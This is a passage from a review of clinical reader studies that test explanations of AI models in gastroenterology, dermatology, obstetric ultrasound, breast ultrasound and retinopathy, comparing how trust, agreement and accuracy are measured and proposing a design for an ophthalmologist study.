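After her work on DR, Storås and other colleagues showed concept explanations to five experienced gastroenterologists who were familiar with machine learning. For *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, the doctors answered a questionnaire about a network that classifies images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal.

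Five doctors saw ordinary heatmaps, TCAV scores, heatmaps for individual concepts, and two kinds of chart that group similar predictions. Three liked the ordinary heatmaps, one had mixed feelings and one disliked them. Three liked the TCAV scores and two didn't. The concept heatmaps carried more information, but three doctors disliked them, and several thought the extra information could be a barrier in the clinic.

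The five doctors each gave a different answer when asked which explanation they would prefer. One wanted a combination of methods, and another wanted no explanations during a procedure because he thought they would be more useful to scientists. Most agreed that a clinician should get only one type of explanation, to keep things simple.

One doctor considered the TCAV scores useful for checking whether the model focuses on the right patterns, but here the scores were falsely reassuring. The polyp concept scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, and the instrument concept had no significant effect, as a doctor would hope. But when the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, the network's accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while its accuracy on normal images rose slightly. The network seems to have learned that instruments are a sign of a normal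 image, although pasting may have disturbed the images in other ways. The doctors could not have suspected this problem from the TCAV plot.

The paper concludes that the explanations are not ready for clinical use but can help developers find weaknesses. It did not measure whether any explanation changed a diagnosis.

### Dermatology clinicians with concept sliders

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, measured diagnoses in a study that used a concept bottleneck model. The 12 participants were doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed the same ten photographs, which showed either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can look similar.

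The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and used them to predict whether the growth was malignant. It was right on 88.5% of its test images but on only seven of the ten images in the study. Each concept had a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the model recalculated its diagnosis whenever someone moved a slider. One of the two groups also saw heatmaps.

Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 interventions on 32 of the 120 images they judged between them. Two people made almost 60 of these. Furby and colleagues count 48 as corrections, in which the participant moved a slider once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. In the other 45, participants moved a slider partway or repeatedly, apparently to explore how the model reacted. The group with heatmaps made only 11 interventions, all exploratory. Only 14 of the 93 interventions changed the model's diagnosis.

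The table shows how often the participants' diagnoses agreed with the model's:

| Agreement with | 88 images judged without moving a slider | 32 images judged after moving a slider |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original diagnosis | 81.8% | 65.6% |
| The model's final diagnosis | 81.8% | 65.6% |
| Any diagnosis the model gave for that image | 81.8% | 78.1% |

Furby and colleagues argue that clinicians who did not use the sliders trusted the model too much, because they agreed with it 81.8% of the time although it was right only 70% of the time. With the sliders, clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, which was close to its accuracy. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. The difference in agreement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03).

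However, the clinicians chose when to use the sliders. They may well have used them when they already doubted the model, in which case disagreement led to the intervention. The researchers also write that agreement rose by almost 13 percentage points after interventions, but agreement with the final diagnosis didn't rise. The 13-point figure compares the original diagnosis with any diagnosis the model gave along the way, so trying several slider positions gave the model more chances to match.

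Accuracy hardly differed between participants who used the sliders (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%; *p* = 0.46). The difference between the group with heatmaps (81.7%) and the group without them (75.0%) was larger but also not significant (*p* = 0.09). All these figures are above the model's 70%, but no participant diagnosed the images without the model, so there is no baseline for judging whether it made them more or less accurate.

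The interventions also mostly did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate, even though its concept values generally matched the dataset's labels at least as well as before. In the simulations on knee x-rays, by contrast, correcting two concepts clearly reduced the model's error.

Furby and colleagues suggest that clinicians and the model give weight to different concepts. Clinicians also changed only two or three of the 22 concepts per image, and half of their interventions were experiments, so they were unlikely to match a simulation that enters correct values in the most helpful order.

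The researchers ran a larger study in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Showing players the model's concepts, such as the total value of their hand, improved their play. With an accurate model, players chose the best move 91.0% of the time with concepts and 84.6% without. With a less accurate model, they did so 81.4% of the time with concepts and 78.1% without. The gain was significant across both models combined (*p* = 0.042). Using the sliders increased players' agreement with the model but did not significantly improve their play.

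This suggests that seeing the concepts may bring most of the benefit, with the sliders adding little. But a few card values are enough to work out the best move in blackjack, and many of the players were novices. A dermatologist can usually recognise a plaque without help, and a list of 22 skin concepts doesn't determine the diagnosis the way card values determine the best move.

### Why trust, agreement and accuracy need separate measures

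A clinician can agree with a model often and still use it well or badly. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 images with two possible diagnoses, and two clinicians each agree with it on 80:

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the model is right (70 images) | 70 | 50 |
| Agrees when the model is wrong (30 images) | 10 | 30 |
| Total agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Clinician's accuracy | 90% | 50% |

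Clinician A corrects most of the model's errors, while clinician B accepts all of its errors and rejects 20 correct answers. Readers could not distinguish the two from a study that reported only how often each clinician agreed with the model.

A rough estimate from the overall figures in Furby and colleagues' study is that participants were right on about 90% of the images the model got right and about half of those it got wrong, assuming every answer was one of the two diagnoses. Some of their errors on the images the model got wrong may have come from following the model, but those images may also have been difficult for anyone. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an unaided reading of the same images.

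Trust is different again, because it is an attitude. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured it with a questionnaire, and measured reliance by how far a clinician's estimate moved towards the model's. This is the published version of the sonographer study in Nicolson's thesis. Its measure of reliance, the weight of advice, is

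*W* = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates a pregnancy at 200 days, the model estimates 220, and the sonographer settles on 215, *W* is (200 − 215) / (200 − 220) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the sonographer kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the model's.

Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own first estimate, or didn't when it was no better. Moving towards a worse estimate is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a better one is under-reliance. This definition doesn't take into account how accurate the final estimate is, so even a careful measure of reliance can't replace a measure of accuracy. For example, if the true age is 210 days and the clinician first estimates 200, sees the model's estimate of 225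 and settles on 210, they have over-relied on the model but reached exactly the right answer.

### Explanations that helped some sonographers and not others

In the study, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a foetus from images of its head. They judged 65 images first on their own, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well, leaving at least a day between stages. The explanations used examples rather than concepts, showing parts of training images that the model had matched to the new one on the principle that "this looks like that".

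The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but this further improvement was not significant. Six clinicians became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit, but those who later said the explanations had helped them tended to improve.

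Clinicians' comments suggest why the results varied. One said the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the test image. Another said the explanations had made them "lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Sonographers normally work out the age from measurements, so both the task and the explanation were unfamiliar to them.

The thesis concludes that explanations can reduce trust, but the evidence is weak. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.45). Measuring only confidence would have made the explanations look successful, because clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly but significantly, from 3.33 to 3.39. However, they were also doing the task for the third time, which may have contributed to the increase.

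The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. With explanations, they under-relied on the model more than twice as often as they over-relied on it, so warnings about blind trust in AI would have been the wrong advice for most of them.

### Confidence scores and over-reliance

Over-reliance is dangerous when a model is wrong but seems certain. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 healthcare professionals, about 60% of them radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked first alone and then with a model that was right about 81% of the time. In later stages, they also saw the model's probability for each diagnosis, the location of the suspected tumour, and areas it had marked with high or low confidence.

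When the model's highest probability was below 90%, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. This is sensible if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. When the probability was 90% or more, participants were about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than when they saw no probability (*p* = 0.020), which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to over-reliance.

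Their data support that interpretation only weakly. The abstract states that high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase was small and not significant (*p* = 0.169). The paper also doesn't report whether the extra mistakes occurred when the model was confident and wrong, the pattern expected from over-reliance. Its table of results lists a larger drop in accuracy for low-confidence predictions, 8.7 points, as far from significant (*p* = 0.675). It is hard to see why the uncertainty would be so much greater for one group than the other. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

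Other evidence points in the same direction as the finding, though. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, identifies 11 that reported trust in line with the AI's competence. Three of these still reported problems with reliance, such as over-reliance or confirmation bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

The same could happen with lesion concepts if a doctor mistakes a high haemorrhage score for confidence in the grade. Showing a probability for the grade, separate from those for the lesions, would make this mistake less likely.

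Showing the explanation later may help as well. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested this with eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. The professionals received the AI's suggestions either at the start or after finishing their own scoring, with or without explanations. When the suggestions came after scoring, explained ones improved the detection of individual events by about 30% compared with unexplained ones. Explanations and later checks both took more time, and most participants preferred to have help from the start, even though later checks with explanations produced the best scoring.

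Experience also affects how people use explanations. When Zhu and colleagues evaluated AICare with 16 clinicians, the senior ones questioned the model's evidence and looked for flaws in it, while the junior ones used it to organise their own analysis. Workload fell and confidence rose, but accuracy stayed about the same. In DR screening, trained graders often read the photographs instead of ophthalmologists, so results from specialists may not apply to them.

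### Earlier reader studies in retinopathy and melanoma

Ophthalmologists have tested explanations of a DR grader, but the explanations were heatmaps rather than concepts. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), Rory Sayres and colleagues at Google had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 photographs without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. Without help, the ophthalmologists detected 79.4% of eyes with moderate or worse disease. They detected 87.5% with the grades and 88.7% with both the grades and a heatmap.

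Most of the benefit came from the model's grades. Compared with no help, seeing the grades and heatmap together made readers more accurate on eyes with DR but less accurate on eyes without it. Accuracy probably fell on eyes without DR because a heatmap marks some part of the retina even when there is nothing to find, and a reader may mistake the mark for a lesion. A lesion list might avoid this problem because it can show that every lesion is absent. Readers were also more confident with the model's help, and they took longer.

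The largest test of explanations similar to concept-based ones comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Tirtha Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians diagnose skin lesions without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with an added explanation that named the features dermatologists look for and marked them in the image. The AI's diagnosis improved the clinicians' accuracy. Adding the explanations further increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy beyond that.

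The studies that measured performance differ in task, explanation and comparison, so the table does not rank the methods:

| Study | Clinicians | Explanation | Effect on performance | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayres and colleagues | 10 | Heatmap | Little gain over grades alone; more errors in healthy eyes than without help | Assistance raised confidence and grading time |
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 | Named features marked in the image | No significant gain over the AI's diagnosis alone | Trust and confidence rose |
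| Furby and colleagues | 12 | Concepts with sliders | No significant difference between users and non-users of the sliders | Lower agreement on images where clinicians used sliders |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | Matching parts of training images | No significant gain over the model's estimate alone | Confidence rose slightly; no clear change in trust |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 | Probabilities and tumour location | Slightly lower accuracy with high-confidence predictions | Low confidence reduced trust and agreement |
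| Kraft and colleagues | 8 | Which signals influenced the AI | Better detection when used as a later check | Scoring took longer |
| Zhu and colleagues | 16 | Risk over time and main risk factors | About the same accuracy as without the tool | Workload fell and confidence rose |

In studies that compared predictions with and without explanations, the explanations usually improved accuracy little or not at all. Kraft and colleagues found the clearest gain, in a task that used signals instead of images. Confidence rose more consistently than accuracy. Pathologists' trust in SMILY also rose, with no detectable change in accuracy.

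Small samples may explain part of this, as with SMILY, but the melanoma study was much larger and still found no clear gain.

Explanations may also add little when the model's answer has already helped. A clinician who accepts a correct diagnosis can't become more accurate by learning the reasons for it. An explanation can improve accuracy only by persuading clinicians to accept a correct answer they would have rejected, or to reject a wrong one they would have accepted. If it makes the model more convincing in every case, clinicians will accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its correct ones.

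### The missing test with ophthalmologists

Storås and Sundgaard named feedback from ophthalmologists as the next step for their concept explanations of diabetic retinopathy grades. In a later study, Storås asked gastroenterologists instead. Sayres and colleagues showed ophthalmologists heatmaps without lesion names, and Xu and colleagues report no corrections made by ophthalmologists. It is unclear whether any other group has tested lesion concepts with ophthalmologists.

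In such a test, each reader would need to grade photographs without help, with the model's grade, and with both the grade and its lesion explanation. The order of the conditions should vary between readers, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. The photographs should include many healthy eyes, given how heatmaps affected readers in the earlier study. They should also include enough images that the model grades wrongly to show whether readers catch its mistakes. If the model grades 80% of photographs correctly, a set of 50 contains only about ten mistakes, which is too few.

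The most informative photographs would be those where the model gets the lesions, the grade or both wrong. In some, it would report the correct lesions but the wrong grade, for example by grading an eye below severe when it has enough haemorrhages to be severe. In others, it would give the correct grade but report IRMA that isn't there. Readers' answers would show whether they check the lesions and whether a correct lesion list leads them to accept a wrong grade.

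The researchers could add a condition in which the lesion list comes from another patient with the same predicted grade. If readers were just as confident and at least as accurate with that list, they would not be using the explanation to examine the eye.
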